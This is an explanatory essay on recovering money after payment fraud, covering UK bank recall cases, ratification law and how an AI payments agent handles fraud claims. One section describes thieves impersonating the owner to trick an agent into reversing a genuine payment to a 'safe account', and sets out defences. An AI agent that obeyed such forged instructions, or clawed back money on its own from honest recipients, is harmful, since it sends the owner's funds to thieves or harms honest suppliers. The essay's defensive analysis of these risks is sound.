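CCP Graduate School, a British company, discovered too late that it had been defrauded. Fraudsters tricked it into making 15 payments, totalling about £416,000, to an account at Santander in September and October 2016. They moved the money on soon after each payment arrived. Mrs Justice Eady's 2025 judgment in *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* records that only £5.39 was left by the end of 20 October, eight days after the last payment. Another bank raised the alarm the next morning. The banks recovered about £10,700,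 less than 3% of the total.

The FBI advises victims to contact their bank immediately, ask for a recall and file a complaint whatever the amount. They should also ask for a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover the recipient's bank if it freezes money that turns out to be legitimate. An AI agent can fill in the transaction details within seconds, but it has no money to back such a promise. The owner should give the agent permission in advance to report suspected fraud and request a recall, because the money may otherwise disappear while she is asleep or on a flight.

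### Whether a bank has to try

In *Philipp*, the UK Supreme Court allowed the claim about Barclays' late recall attempt to continue, but did not decide whether a bank has a duty to attempt a recall. In *CCP Graduate School v National Westminster Bank* (2024), CCP tried to extend the idea by suing both its own bank, NatWest, and Santander, which had held the fraudsters' account. A High Court judge, Master Brown, dismissed the claim against NatWest. But he thought it arguable that Santander had a duty to help retrieve the money, because a recall may depend on each bank in the chain passing an indemnity to the next.

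Eady overturned that part of the decision a year later. Santander had no relationship with CCP, and its duty was to obey its own customer. If it had to try to recover money whenever a stranger alleged fraud, it would be in the "impossible position" of judging the allegation in a hurry. She also noted that, under *Philipp*, even the victim's own bank needs the customer's instructions before it tries to reverse a payment.

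This leaves victims to argue that their own bank should have acted faster. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court Finds "Retrieval Duty" Arguable Against Sending Bank* (2025) describes a claim by Dawn Barclay-Ross against Starling Bank. She said fraud had led her to send money to accounts abroad and that Starling handled the recovery negligently. Starling had asked an American bank to return some of the money but got no answer. The High Court struck out parts of her claim but let her rewrite the part about recovery. Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court allows claim based on retrieval duty of sending bank* (2025) says the duty might require a bank to ask what the customer wants and then use due care in trying to get her money back.

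Even a successful claim might not be worth much, because the customer can claim only for the lost chance of recovery. If a prompt recall would have had a 40% chance of saving £10,000, she might get £4,000. No trial has decided whether the duty exists. RPC reported in 2026 that the claims against Starling and another payment firm, Revolut, had been discontinued or settled.

An AI agent shouldn't assume that the bank will act without a clear request. With the owner's permission, the agent should ask for the recall in writing, note the time, and ask again if nobody answers.

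### Why a victim might keep the deal

In the earlier example, a thief inside the owner's account has her purchasing agent order ten laptops from a regular supplier. Suppose they were ordered at £600 each, and the price has risen to £750 when she discovers the order before delivery. She needs laptops for new staff, so if the agent cancelled the order automatically, she would pay £1,500 more to replace them.

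She can approve the order instead. This is legally known as ratification, and it gives an unauthorized act the same effect as if she had authorized it from the start, according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. If she had placed the order herself because of a threat or a lie, she would have nothing to ratify, because the order would already be hers. She could keep it by choosing not to set it aside.

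A user's ratification counts only if she knows what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. So if a thief ordered laptops and the agent asks her only "Keep the laptop order?", her yes may not bind her. The agent should tell her that a thief placed the order, where the laptops are going and what they would cost now.

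People can easily misread a victim's conduct as approval. In the American case *Siener v. Zeff*, which the law professor Deborah DeMott discusses in *Ratification*, a lawyer settled his client's car accident claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer that had paid the settlement argued that the client had ratified it, or approved it after the fact, by accepting the fund's money. The court held that this wasn't clear without further investigation, because nothing the client had signed said that taking the money would approve the settlement. An owner who claims a refund should therefore say that she isn't approving the original transaction.

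Keeping the benefit of an act can also count as consent. If the laptops arrive before the owner decides, the agent shouldn't arrange for staff to start using them.

The principal can't wait indefinitely to see how the price moves before deciding whether to ratify a deal. DeMott, the lead drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, compares the right to ratify to a one-sided option, which the principal can use if the market moves in her favour. Countries limit this right in different ways. In the United States, the supplier can withdraw before she ratifies, while English law generally doesn't allow this. German law lets the supplier demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. Most countries also stop her from keeping the parts of a deal she likes and rejecting the rest. Because her time to decide may be limited, the agent should tell her about any deadline when it reports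 the facts.

An owner may also ratify an unauthorized transaction only to limit her losses. In one of DeMott's examples, an agent lends his principal's money without permission, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without releasing the agent from liability. By the same reasoning, an owner who keeps a bad order because cancelling would cost more should not lose any claim she has against the developer of the AI agent that placed it.

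### False claims of coercion

Thieves can also exploit an agent's willingness to undo transactions. The day after an agent pays a genuine invoice, a thief might email it in the owner's name, claiming that someone forced her to approve the payment and asking the agent to get the money back and send it to a "safe account". If the agent believes the story and complies, it will send the owner's money to the thief.

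Fraudsters already use similar stories on people who have lost money, posing as law firms or officials who can recover it. Some have impersonated staff of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. An agent that has just reported a fraud should therefore be especially wary of anyone who contacts it offering to help.

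A claim of coercion or fraud can itself be false. The real owner might order £6,000 of stock, watch its price fall, and then tell her agent that a rival threatened her into buying it. Or, to stop the firm from paying an honest supplier, a stranger might impersonate the supplier and claim that its real account belongs to a thief.

The agent can pause on much weaker evidence than it needs for a reversal, because a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken reversal. Suppose a message says that tomorrow's £840 payment is fraudulent. Waiting a day costs £5 in staff time and goodwill if the message is false, and saves £840 if it is true. On average, the pause is worthwhile if the message has more than about a 0.6% chance of being true, which is £5 ÷ (£5 + £840).

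Suppose the agent has already paid and could take the £840 back by itself. If the claim is false, it takes the money from an honest supplier, which may stop deliveries and cost everyone involved £1,200. Taking the money back is then worthwhile on average only if the claim has more than about a 59% chance of being true. Even that threshold is too low, because the supplier is entitled to the money and should have a chance to answer before anyone takes it.

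Someone could still do serious damage by triggering repeated pauses. If any email can hold up a payment for a day, a competitor could send one every day. A pause should expire unless a known person confirms the claim through a known channel, and repeating the claim without new evidence shouldn't restart the pause. Britain's limit for suspicious payments, the end of the fourth business day after the order, is a reasonable maximum for an ordinary invoice. For wages or an urgent medical bill, the agent should try to reach a person within the hour.

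An indemnity also discourages false claims, because whoever gives it has to pay if the freeze was a mistake. That gives a bank a reason to act quickly without first deciding who is telling the truth.

### When somebody else has a claim to the money

An owner who was defrauded may still not be entitled to take the money back from whoever received it. In the Missouri case, the holder of the fraudulent account was also a victim. An overpayment scammer had told the holder to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Making such a person repay money they have already sent on would only move the loss from one victim to another.

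The thief might also spend the £840 on car repairs. If the garage has done the work and suspects nothing, it has a good argument for keeping the money, much like the honest buyer of a car sold by a fraudster. If the firm uses the same garage, its agent shouldn't deduct £840 from the next bill, because the garage would have to chase the firm for money it had earned, and the owner could face a legal dispute she hadn't chosen.

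The agent can correct the firm's own records, accept a voluntary refund, or cancel an order if the owner wants to and the supplier agrees. If the recipient objects, the agent should give the owner the evidence and let her decide whether to pursue the money in court, where the garage can also give its side.
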